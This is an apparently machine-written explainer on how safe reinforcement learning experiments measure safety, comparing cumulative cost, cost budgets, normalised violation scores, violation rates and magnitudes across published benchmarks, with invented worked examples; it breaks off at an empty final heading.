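# Metrics for safe reinforcement learning: cumulative cost, violation rate and cost-return tradeoffs

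## What does a safe reinforcement learning experiment measure?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that scores harm, and the program has to earn a high reward while keeping the cost low. An experiment therefore reports at least two results for each algorithm, the reward it earned and the cost it incurred. Each result summarizes millions of individual steps, and researchers can compute that summary in several ways.

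### Agents, episodes and return

The learner is called the agent, and the world it acts in is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number measuring how good or bad the current situation is. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, separates deterministic policies, which always give the same action for the same observation, from stochastic ones, which draw the action at random. For a robot, the random draw typically comes from a bell curve centred on one action.

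An episode is one run of steps, from a starting position until the environment ends the run or time is up. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Starting positions vary, and the agent's actions and the environment's responses may vary too, so the same policy produces different returns in different episodes. The usual goal of training is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. In papers, "return" often means this average too.

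### Why safety gets a signal of its own

The simplest way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does something dangerous, but it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle wider than the safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred very high safety costs. With a weight of 5, it kept the costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

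Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who knows the required level of safety cannot work out before training which penalty will produce it. A penalty that yields a careful agent by the end of training may also allow considerable harm during training. They proposed treating the task and the harm separately, with a reward for the task, a cost for the harm and a limit on the cost. They argued that a limit also suits the usual form of a safety requirement, because beyond some point reducing the cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer.

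Metrics built on the cost signal do not count harm that the signal leaves out, so an unsafe agent can score well if the cost function is badly written. Critics of using constraints say that the approach merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues replied that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjectured that a rule against striking humans would transfer between jobs more easily than a reward for assembling widgets. This is a fair defence of training agents with constraints, but it does less to resolve the problem of measuring their safety.

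### The constrained problem and the algorithms that attack it

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost for each step and a budget, written d. (Papers also call the budget the threshold or the cost limit.) Write R for the sum of rewards over an episode, C for the sum of costs, and E for the expected value. The problem is then:

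maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

C is the episodic cost. A policy is feasible if its expected episodic cost is within the budget. The general model allows several costs, each with its own budget, but Ray and colleagues combined all safety requirements into a single cost, and many later experiments do the same.

A Lagrangian method multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts it from the reward and trains the agent on the difference. It raises the weight while measured cost is over budget and lowers it while cost is under budget.

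At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) searches only policies close to the current one. Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it selects the one with the highest estimated return. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at lowering cost.

CPO has the stronger theoretical guarantee. Achiam and colleagues (2017) proved a bound on how far each of its idealised updates can exceed the cost limit, whereas a Lagrangian method is guaranteed to produce a feasible policy only once training has converged. Their experiments were consistent with this, as CPO kept cost near the limit while the cost of the Lagrangian-style comparison swung above and below it. Ray and colleagues later found the reverse. Across 18 tasks, CPO's cost above the limit averaged 0.59 times that of an unconstrained agent, against 0.03 times for a Lagrangian method. They attributed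 the difference to approximation errors in CPO and to harder tasks. They had also left out the learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used to add a safety margin to the cost. In most of the 2017 tasks, the main comparison used this padded cost instead of the true cost, so the two papers' conflicting results are partly about different quantities.

Several other algorithms appear again and again in the experiments.

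| Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|
| TRPO and PPO | Ignore cost and raise the return in small steps, TRPO by limiting the distance between successive policies and PPO by clipping each update |
| SAC | Ignores cost, learns from a store of past steps and favours some randomness in its actions |
| PPO-, TRPO- and SAC-Lagrangian | Add a Lagrangian weight on cost to the algorithm named |
| PID-Lagrangian | Adjusts the weight with a feedback controller, to damp its swings |
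| PPOCost | Runs PPO with cost counted as negative reward |
| P3O | Raises a penalty on cost step by step when the policy breaks the constraint |
| FOCOPS | Maximises reward among nearby policies while bounding expected cost |
| CRPO | Improves reward when estimated cost is within budget and reduces cost when it is not |
| Sauté RL | Shows the agent how much of its budget remains and penalises it once the budget is gone |

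### A robot among hazards

Much of the evidence comes from a small family of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues released the original set, Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a version that runs on graphics processors and is fast enough for much larger experiments.

In the typical task, Goal, a robot has to reach a marked circle on a flat floor, and the circle moves elsewhere each time the robot arrives. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it. Hazards are flat patches scattered over the floor. They do not block the robot, so the shortest route often runs through them, but each step inside one adds 1 to the cost. The layout changes every episode, so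 the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

An episode in Safety Gym lasts 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, so the episodic cost is the number of unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, or 2.5% of the episode. An agent that ignores cost exceeds the budget by an amount that depends heavily on the task. In the results of Ji and colleagues, PPO's cost was 1.93 times the budget, or about 48 unsafe steps, with the Point robot on the first constrained level of Goal. With a car-like robot that had to press buttons, it was 16 times the budget, or about 400 unsafe steps.

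Ray and colleagues describe the budget as a setting that a human picks, and nothing in the physics of the task makes 25 the right number. Later work kept the figure even where it defined cost differently. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium where the cost of a step is the sum of the rules it breaks, so one step can have a cost above 1. In CRAX, the cost of the round hazards in the Goal task rises from zero at the edge to its full value at the centre, so a cost of 25 no longer means 25 unsafe steps. The cost signal also has gaps. On the first constrained level of Goal in Safety Gym, the robot can knock into a vase without adding to the cost.

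### From one step to one score

A published score in CRAX combines costs from many steps, episodes, training runs and tasks. The simulator assigns a cost to each step, and the sum over an episode is the episodic cost. Tomilin and colleagues estimate a trained policy's expected cost by averaging the episodic cost over 128 test episodes. Because training involves chance, they repeat it from ten seeds (the random numbers that start a training run) and average the results, which gives one cost for each algorithm on each task. The score is the percentage of the eight tasks on which that cost stayed below 25. PPO-Lagrangian's score of 88% on the easiest level means seven tasks out of eight, and is based on 10,240 test episodes.

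Other benchmarks normalize returns before averaging over tasks, because rewards come on different scales in different tasks. Ray and colleagues divide each algorithm's return by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task. Ji and colleagues do the same and express cost as a multiple of the budget. In one comparison, they divide the average normalized return over ten tasks by the average normalized cost. Of the four algorithms from their own library that they compared this way, PPO-Lagrangian scored highest, at 0.64. Its average cost was 0.69 of the budget, but it exceeded the budget on three of the ten tasks, by 50% on one of them. Very low costs on other tasks, such as 0.04 of the budget for a running robot, pulled the average down.

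Researchers also have to decide whether late costs count as much as early ones. Much of the theory uses a discounted sum, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ to the power t, with γ slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, the value Tetteh and Fleming used in training their own algorithm, an unsafe step at the start of an episode counts as 1 and one at step 500 counts as less than 0.01. A discounted budget of 25 would then permit about 250 unsafe steps spread evenly over 1,000, ten times as many as an undiscounted budget of 25. Tomilin and colleagues define their problem with discounted cost but report undiscounted cost. Tetteh and Fleming also discount in training but not in testing. This is common practice, and OpenAI remarks that deep reinforcement learning tends not to distinguish clearly between the two. The undiscounted figure is easier to interpret because it counts every unsafe step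 equally.

Researchers can test the safety of the final policy or add up all the harm done during training. If a robot learns in a simulator before it starts work, the final policy is what matters. If it learns on a factory floor, harm during training matters too, because unsafe steps can hurt real people and damage machines. Ray and colleagues record both measures.

The last choice, which is easy to overlook, is whether to test a stochastic policy with the randomness it had during training. Researchers can keep that randomness or always take the action at the center of the policy's bell curve. Tetteh and Fleming remove the randomness, run 100 episodes, and compute the statistics for each training run before averaging over runs. Test results can differ a lot from the training log. One of their runs with a simulated four-legged robot logged a return of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through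 training, but the final policy scored −628 when tested without randomness. This was a single run, and some of that drop may have come from the remaining third of training rather than from removing the randomness. Still, two papers that make this choice differently can report quite different figures for the same network.

### Three policies

An invented example shows the effect of the averaging. Three policies, A, B and C, attempt a task like Goal with a cost budget of d = 25. Each policy runs for ten test episodes, and each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost.

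| Policy | Episodic cost in the ten episodes | Mean cost | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 in every episode | 20 | 10 |
| B | 0 in nine episodes, 150 in one | 15 | 14 |
| C | 26 in every episode | 26 | 16 |

B's mean is (9 × 0 + 150) / 10 = 15. If we take these means as the expected costs, A and B are feasible and C is not, and B has a lower cost and a higher return than A. But B is also the only policy that spent 150 steps of an episode inside a hazard, while C never exceeded the budget by more than one step, so it isn't obvious which of the three is safest.

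## What does average cost per episode say about safety?

The usual ranking rule puts policy C last of the three, because its mean episodic cost of 26 is over the budget of 25. The rule comes from the evaluation protocol that Ray and colleagues published with Safety Gym in November 2019. Other researchers have since rebuilt the simulators and developed many new algorithms, but papers from 2026 still score safety in much the same way.

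### The 2019 protocol

Ray and colleagues tracked three metrics throughout each training run: average return, average episodic cost, and cost rate, which they chose because it counts every unsafe step in training. They ranked any agent over budget below any agent within budget. When two agents are within budget and have trained for equally long, one dominates if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. They present these as common rules but accept that some situations need different ones.

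The cost of the final policy therefore determines only whether an agent passes. A final cost of 5 counts the same as a final cost of 24, unless the agent's cost rate is also lower.

To compare algorithms over many tasks, they used PPO as the yardstick. Suppose an algorithm finishes training on a task with average return R, average episodic cost C and cost rate ρ. Its scores are:

normalised return = R / R(PPO)

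normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

Here ε is one millionth, and it prevents division by zero when PPO's cost equals the budget. If PPO's cost on a task is 100 and the budget is 25, an algorithm with a cost of 40 has a violation of (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.2. An algorithm with a cost of 10 has a violation of 0 rather than a negative value, so a cost below the budget on one task cannot offset an overrun on another.

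The 0.2 means that the algorithm's excess cost is a fifth of PPO's, which is trained without regard to safety. It is easy to misread as a share of episodes or a fraction of the budget. If PPO's cost on the task were only 50, the same cost of 40 would score 0.6.

Ray and colleagues averaged these scores over 18 tasks, with three seeds per task and d = 25.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
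|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method and removed about 40% of PPO's excess cost. It still ranks last among the three constrained methods because the protocol requires an average violation of zero, or within noise of zero, before returns are compared. Ray and colleagues treated 0.018 and 0.026 as close enough to zero. The protocol does not rank one Lagrangian method above the other, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

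The rule ranks agents without regard to how far they exceed the budget or how much return they give up to stay within it, so it places the Lagrangian agent above CPO in both of the following cases. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO had a violation of 1.065, which means it exceeded the budget by more than PPO, which ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of 0.021 and a normalised return of 0.0, so it was safe by the protocol's standard but useless at the task. Few people would object to ranking it above CPO there. The ranking is harder to judge on the six tasks with the simple Point robot, where CPO matched PPO's return (1.005) with about a third of its excess cost (0.353), while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 with a violation of 0.014.

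Researchers still normally check whether a policy is feasible before they compare rewards. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain that cost determines which policies are feasible, and reward ranks those that are. One of their main results is therefore the number of tasks on which their method met the safety constraint, 35 out of 38. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also treat cost as a constraint and reward as the way to rank feasible policies, but they point out that the acceptable cost differs between deployments. They train a single policy that takes the cost limit as an input, so users can change the limit without retraining.

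### Cost as a multiple of the budget

Much of this newer work is offline, meaning that the agent learns from recorded episodes and never acts during training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published recordings for 38 tasks from three simulators, along with a scoring method that later papers have copied. Normalised return places the worst recorded return on a task at 0 and the best at 1. Normalised cost is

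(C + ε) / (d + ε)

where C is again the average episodic cost and ε is a positive constant that keeps the formula usable when the budget is zero. Liu and colleagues mark an agent as safe if the result is below 1. They also rank the aims of an evaluation by importance, with compliance first and reward within the safe set second.

The "safe" label depends only on cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested CPQ, a method that penalises unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe, on a task where a four-legged robot has to run without speeding. CPQ counts as safe on that task because its normalised cost was 0.00, even though its normalised return was −1.01, about as far below the worst recorded episode as the best one is above it.

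Dividing by the budget makes the score easy to read but hides the budget. For Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Su and colleagues list budgets of 20, 40 and 80, while Keswani and colleagues use 10, so a score of 1 can mean a cost of 10 or of 80 in the same simulator. Liu and colleagues (2023) and Keswani and colleagues (2026) both tested plain imitation of all the recorded data on a task where a car drives to a goal. Liu and colleagues reported a score of 0.33, which is safe, and Keswani and colleagues reported 1.54, which is not. With the budgets above, those scores correspond to average costs of about 11 and 15, so most of the difference between the scores comes from the budgets.

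The formula behaves worst when the budget is close to zero. The table shows results for an agent that averages one unsafe step per episode, using two made-up values of ε.

| Budget d | Score with ε = 0.01 | Score with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 101 | 2 |

The constant ε never changes whether an agent is over budget, because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when C exceeds d. It does affect the size of the score, and so how heavily a task with a tiny budget weighs in an average. At a budget of zero, a policy that never does anything unsafe scores ε/ε = 1. Liu and colleagues require a score below 1, so this policy would fail. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) accepts scores up to and including 1, so it would pass. Keswani and colleagues leave ε out and allow only positive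 budgets. The choice matters little at a budget of 10, but zero is the natural budget for a harm that must never happen, and there the raw cost is more informative than the ratio.

The formula also has no floor at the budget, so when results are averaged over tasks, costs below the budget can offset overruns and hide them. This happened for PPO-Lagrangian in the results of Ji and colleagues. Su and colleagues report that their method's cost averaged 0.73 times the budget over 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but it was 2.14 and 1.90 times the budget on two tasks in which a car drives in circles. The clipped violation metric from 2019 would have shown these overruns in the average, because it counts any cost below the budget as zero violation.

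Averaging can also hide a budget violation within a single task. Following Liu and colleagues, Su and colleagues average each task's main score over three budgets. In a separate experiment, they trained one policy per budget on an easy driving task. The normalised costs were 0.26 at a budget of 10, 1.08 at 20 and 0.81 at 40. The average is 0.72, which counts as safe, although the policy trained for a budget of 20 exceeded its budget. Users of *DSRL*, the software that accompanies the benchmark, set the target cost before computing a score, so they can report results for each budget separately.

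### What the mean leaves out

The mean doesn't show how cost is spread over episodes, so policy B passes even though one of its episodes had a cost of six times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also report the average cost of the 10% of episodes with the highest cost.

They point out that averaging also hides the distribution of costs during training. If two policies have the same mean cost, a Lagrangian method adjusts its weight by the same amount for both, however differently their costs are distributed. The update therefore doesn't push the agent to prefer many mildly unsafe episodes to a few terrible ones.

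The mean sets a weak limit on how often very costly episodes can occur. Cost cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the mean is within budget, at most one episode in k can cost k times the budget or more. A Safety Gym episode can cost at most 1,000, which is 40 times the budget of 25. A feasible policy could therefore spend every step of one episode in 40 inside a hazard.

Theoretical guarantees may also limit only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during training satisfies a constraint on expected cost. The paper states that individual episodes may still exceed the budget. If the probability is 95%, every policy has an acceptable average cost in at least 95% of training runs, but the share of safe episodes could be lower than 95%.

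The reported figure usually also averages over training runs, which can hide a policy that fails. Keswani and colleagues report that their method, FOCAL, satisfied the limits on every task. On one car-driving task, its normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Three non-negative numbers can have that mean and standard deviation only if one is about 1.9 and the other two are close to zero. So one of the three trained policies had a cost of nearly twice the budget, even though the task was counted as satisfying the limit.

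FOCAL also shows that the standard score can measure a different kind of safety from the one a method is designed to achieve. During training, FOCAL estimates whether the agent can still avoid every future violation from each state, and it tries to reduce violations where the agent can't. The test checks only average cost per episode. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and explain that they kept the standard protocol so that others could compare results. On one of the driving tasks, FOCAL had a normalised cost of 0.94 with a budget of 5, so it passed despite an average cost of 4.7 per episode.

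### What one unit of cost stands for

By default, Safety Gym's cost is an indicator, 0 or 1 per step. The simulator includes flat hazards on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. It reports a separate cost for each kind at every step, but the 2019 protocol uses only an aggregate, which is 1 whenever anything unsafe happens. A robot that hits a gremlin while standing in a hazard therefore adds 1, the same as for the hazard alone.

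Two policies with an average cost of 20 may thus behave very differently. One might clip the edges of floor patches while the other keeps running into moving objects. An engineer would want to fix these faults differently, and would probably worry much more about the second. The simulator already records the breakdown by hazard, so publishing it would take almost no extra work.

Counting unsafe steps also measures how long a violation lasts rather than how bad it is. A robot that drives through a hazard at twice the speed spends half as many steps there and incurs half the cost. A collision may last only one step, so a policy that hit something once in every episode could have an average cost of 1, or 4% of the budget, however hard it hit. In the running tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, each step above the speed limit likewise costs 1, however far the robot exceeds the limit.

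Graded costs are the obvious remedy. In CRAX, for example, hazards carry a higher cost towards the centre, and Su and colleagues describe the costs in MetaDrive, the driving simulator in the offline benchmark, as continuous rather than 0 or 1. But somebody then has to decide how many small violations equal a large one. Once an episode's costs are summed, fifty steps at 0.1 and a single event at 5 give the same total. Some methods also discard the grading. Before learning which states are dangerous, FOCAL and the 2024 diffusion method both convert cost into a signal that is −1 if the cost is zero and a fixed positive number otherwise. FOCAL sets that number to 25. On a task with graded costs, the part of the agent that judges danger therefore receives the same value for a trivial violation as for a grave one.

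### Is a budget the right form for a safety requirement?

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements have a saturation point, at which they are satisfied. This argument also justifies a pass mark, since it is a good reason to score average costs of 5 and 24 the same. They contrast this with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trades off several goals and has no standard equivalent of a saturation point.

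This is plausible for some harms. A motor tolerates some heat, and keeping it below that level brings little benefit. It is much less plausible for collisions with people, where each one avoided is a gain. Ray and colleagues also don't apply the idea consistently. They defend the cost rate, which includes cost incurred below the budget, by arguing that equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk. If that is right, a policy with a cost of 5 is safer than one with a cost of 24, and a score that treats them alike loses information about safety.

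Their other argument, that nobody can tell in advance which fixed penalty will deliver the required level of safety, is stronger. A budget sets the requirement in the same units as the measured cost, so anyone can check afterwards whether the agent met it. An agent can still exceed its budget. Su and colleagues trained a model that takes its permitted cost as an input and, as a safety margin, gave it only 70% of the true budget. On one driving task its cost was still 1.85 times the true budget. That failure was clear from comparing the cost with the budget, but a penalty weight alone provides no target for such a comparison.

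Neither argument resolves the objection that the cost function may be wrong. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case. They relabelled some recorded high-cost episodes as low-cost, raised their recorded rewards, and trained agents on the corrupted data. Several algorithms deteriorated sharply. CPQ, for example, earned much less reward and incurred more cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The damage was visible because only the training data were wrong, and the simulator still computed costs correctly during testing. If the cost function itself is wrong, testing cannot reveal the error because it uses the same function as training.

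## What does a violation rate count?

Many papers report a violation rate alongside the average cost, because an average does not show how often an agent was unsafe. Some define the rate as the fraction of steps that were unsafe, and others as the fraction of episodes that were unsafe. Papers also differ on what makes an episode unsafe. Depending on the definition, policy A from the earlier example has a violation rate of 0%, 2% or 100%.

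### Steps, episodes and time

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, divide the number of unsafe steps in a test episode by the length of the episode. On a task where a four-legged robot has to stay below a speed limit, an agent that ignored cost was speeding in 95% of its steps, compared with 0.63% for an agent using their method.

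Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, count episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget of 25, so an episode can include 25 unsafe steps without counting as a violation. They mostly count training episodes, while some other papers count training epochs. They report that their method cuts violations by up to 74%, which refers to the share of episodes over budget.

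*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter count. Several simulated agents have to avoid obstacles and one another, and an episode counts as a violation if they incur any safety penalty, however small or brief. The violation rate is the share of such episodes among 100 test episodes.

Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, measure the fraction of each test run spent in violation and average it over 30 runs. Their agent adjusts the output of a simulated nuclear reactor to follow grid demand, while two temperatures must stay within limits.

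To compare the four, let N be the number of episodes, T the number of steps in an episode, u the number of unsafe steps in that episode, and C the episode's cost. Each of the three policies ran for ten episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of d = 25.

| What the rate counts | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | sum of u / sum of T | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Time in violation | average of u / T over episodes | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
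| Episodes over budget | episodes with C > d, divided by N | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | episodes with u > 0, divided by N | 100% | 10% | 100% |

B is the safest policy by three of these measures and A is the safest by the other. B is the safest when we count unsafe steps, because its 150 unsafe steps, all from one episode, are averaged over 10,000 steps. A is the safest when we count episodes over budget, because its 20 unsafe steps per episode are within the budget. If any unsafe step makes an episode a violation, an episode with 20 unsafe steps counts the same as one with 150, and B is the safest because nine of its episodes had none.

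The rate of episodes over budget is also very sensitive to the budget. A and C differ by only six unsafe steps per episode, yet their rates are 0% and 100%. If the budget were 26 instead of 25, C's rate would drop to 0% without any change in its behaviour.

The first two rows match only because all the episodes have the same length. Suppose one episode lasts 100 steps, 50 of them unsafe, and another lasts 900 steps, all safe. Pooling the steps gives 50/1,000, or 5%, while averaging the two episodes' rates gives 25%. An agent can also lower both measures by spending extra time in safe states. If it crosses a hazard in 5 steps and reaches its goal after 100, its rate is 5%, but if it idles somewhere safe for another 900 steps, its rate falls to 0.5%.

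### Which constraint does each rate test?

Three kinds of safety requirement are common in this literature, and each needs a different rate.

The standard constrained problem limits expected cost, E[C] ≤ d. When every episode has 1,000 steps, the rate per step is the average episodic cost divided by 1,000, so it adds no information. A and B still pass, and C still fails.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode. If a bad episode is one that exceeds the budget, the constraint is P(C > d) ≤ δ, where δ is a small probability that the designer chooses. The share of episodes over budget estimates P(C > d), although checking a small δ takes many test episodes. With δ at 5%, A passes and B fails.

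A policy can satisfy the expected-cost constraint and still exceed the budget in almost every episode. If its cost is 26 in 25 out of every 26 episodes and 0 in the other one, its mean is exactly 25, yet it is over budget 96% of the time. Trained agents show a milder version of the same gap. On a task where a swimming robot has to keep its speed down, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report two final policies with average costs within the budget of 25:

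| Final policy | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID-controlled weight | 22.44 | 28% |
| TRPO with a PID-controlled weight | 21.34 | 38% |

The policy with the lower average cost broke the budget more often.

A state-wise constraint requires every state the agent visits to be safe. Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that a budget for the whole episode suits things like energy consumption, whereas avoiding accidents requires a limit at every step. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) also replaces the expected-cost budget with a limit at every step. It uses a function h that is positive in unsafe states and requires the largest value of h over the run to be at most zero. In its tests on simulated aircraft, a run counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe.

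The matching rate is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step, and it has to be zero. All three example policies fail this requirement.

Sun and colleagues show how to get from an expected cost to a chance constraint. They want a high probability that the reactor stays within its limits for an entire run. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe, a rule known as the union bound. That sum is also the expected number of unsafe steps. For a single limit, with each unsafe step costing 1, this gives:

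P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[C]

So an expected cost of at most 0.05 guarantees that at least 95% of episodes are entirely safe. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because it only bounds the probability of an unsafe episode at 25, and no probability exceeds 1. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method is conservative. Unsafe steps tend to cluster, which can make the bound very loose. Policy B, for example, has an average cost of 15, but only 10% of its episodes contain an unsafe step.

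Papers do not always report the rate that matches their constraint. Sun and colleagues constrain the probability of an entirely safe run, but none of their three evaluation metrics measures the share of such runs. Their best agent was in violation 0.15% of the time, or for about 100 steps across 30 test runs of 2,250 steps each. Those steps could all fall in one run, leaving 97% of runs entirely safe, or be spread evenly across the runs, leaving none entirely safe.

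The 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. They train agents to keep expected future cost at or below 0.1 from every state they visit. An unsafe step has a cost of 1, so an agent that met this limit would never take one. But they report unsafe steps as a share of the episode, and unless that share is zero, readers can't tell from it how many episodes broke the constraint. Wang and colleagues use a rate that matches their constraint, since they require safety at every moment and count any episode with a violation.

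Li and colleagues use the strict test for their aircraft but return to the usual budget of 25 for two speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. On the swimming task, their method had an average cost of 0.5, and RESPO, an earlier method that also aims at state-wise safety, had 8.4. Both are within budget. Each episode's cost is a whole number of steps, so an average of 0.5 means that at least half of the episodes had no speeding, while an average of 8.4 could occur even if every episode had some.

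### How far over the limit?

A rate of episodes over budget counts an overrun of one step the same as an overrun of a hundred. Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also report the violation magnitude, which is the average of C − d over the episodes that exceeded the budget. In the example, B has a rate of 10% and a magnitude of 125, while C has a rate of 100% and a magnitude of 1.

Violation rate and magnitude can also move in opposite directions when an algorithm changes. The paper's method, ADRC-Lagrangian, adjusts the weight on cost using a running estimate of the disturbances that push cost away from its target. With TRPO on the swimming task, replacing PID control with this method lowered the violation rate from 35.4% to 11.3% but raised the magnitude from 1.78 to 2.44.

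How much worse depends on which episodes are averaged, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its formula averages over violating episodes only. But in one result, for a racing car driving to a goal, 75.3% of episodes were over budget, the magnitude was 19.9 and the average cost was 42.6. Under the formula, the average cost could be at most 25 + 0.753 × 19.9, or about 40, even if every other episode used its whole budget of 25. The numbers fit if the magnitude averages over all episodes, with those within budget counted as zero.

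The two readings give quite different accounts of the swimming result:

| Quantity | PID control | ADRC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes over budget | 35.4% | 11.3% |
| Reported magnitude | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| *If the magnitude averages over violating episodes* | | |
| Excess per violating episode | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| Excess per episode overall | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| *If the magnitude averages over all episodes* | | |
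| Excess per violating episode | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Excess per episode overall | 1.78 | 2.44 |

The new method cut the total excess by more than half on the first reading, but on the second it increased the total by 37% and made a typical violation four times as large. A magnitude is hard to use unless the paper makes clear which episodes it covers.

Sun and colleagues added a measure of size for a similar reason. Their cost is 1 whenever a temperature is outside its limit, however far outside, and large temperature swings can damage components. Their mean distance of violation adds up how far the temperatures went past the two limits and averages the result over all test runs. One agent, whose neural network had a memory of earlier states, was in violation 8.0% of the time with a mean distance of 0.0016. Another, trained with a fixed penalty weight of 0.2, was in violation 9.2% of the time with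 a mean distance of 0.2611, about 160 times as large despite the similar violation rate.

### Agents that are safe because they do nothing

An agent that never moves can score zero on every violation rate and every magnitude. Papers usually deal with this by reporting return as well, which leaves the reader with two numbers to weigh. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose a single number instead, the safe goal count. It is the number of training episodes in which the agent reached its goal and kept every cost within its budget:

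safe goal count = number of episodes with (goal reached) and (C ≤ d)

The test environment was a simple world of connected rooms, where the agent has to reach a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a marked area. The cost budget was 5. Each step also lowers the return by 0.01, and an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps. Four algorithms were compared, including SafeDSR, which is the paper's own method, and PCPO, a variant of CPO that projects each update back towards the constraint. These results are for the two-room version and average the middle half of ten training runs, with return and cost measured at the end of training.

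| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Goals reached | Safe goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a PID-controlled weight | −10.0 | 0.0 | 15 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.7 | 36.7 | 10,034 | 3.5 |
| SafeDSR | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3,491 | 2,138 |
| PCPO | −8.1 | 330 | 140 | 0 |

The TRPO agent had a perfect safety record at the end of training, but its return of −10 is what an agent gets by using all 1,000 steps without reaching the goal. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return and reached the goal about 10,000 times, but almost always by spending too long in the marked area. Neither strategy earns a high safe goal count. SafeDSR had an advantage in this comparison because Girstl and colleagues tuned it for this work but ran the other algorithms, except for a baseline of their own, with default settings.

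The count also has weaknesses. PCPO and the TRPO agent have the same count, although PCPO spent 330 steps per episode in the marked area and the TRPO agent spent none. A "safe" goal can include up to five unsafe steps, so the count measures whether agents stay within a budget, not whether they satisfy a state-wise constraint. Because all the algorithms trained for the same number of steps, an agent that finishes its episodes quickly also has more chances to reach a safe goal. In the one-room version, SafeDQN, a simpler method from the same paper, reached 8,164 safe goals and SafeDSR reached 3,792, but only 51% of SafeDQN's goals were safe, compared with 56% of SafeDSR's.

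Li and colleagues' methods predict which starting states are safe, and the false-safe rate is the share of the states declared safe that turn out to be unsafe. A method can lower this rate by declaring fewer states safe, just as an agent can avoid violations by attempting less. Li and colleagues therefore report it together with coverage, the share of all starting states that the method declared safe.

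## How is harm during training counted?

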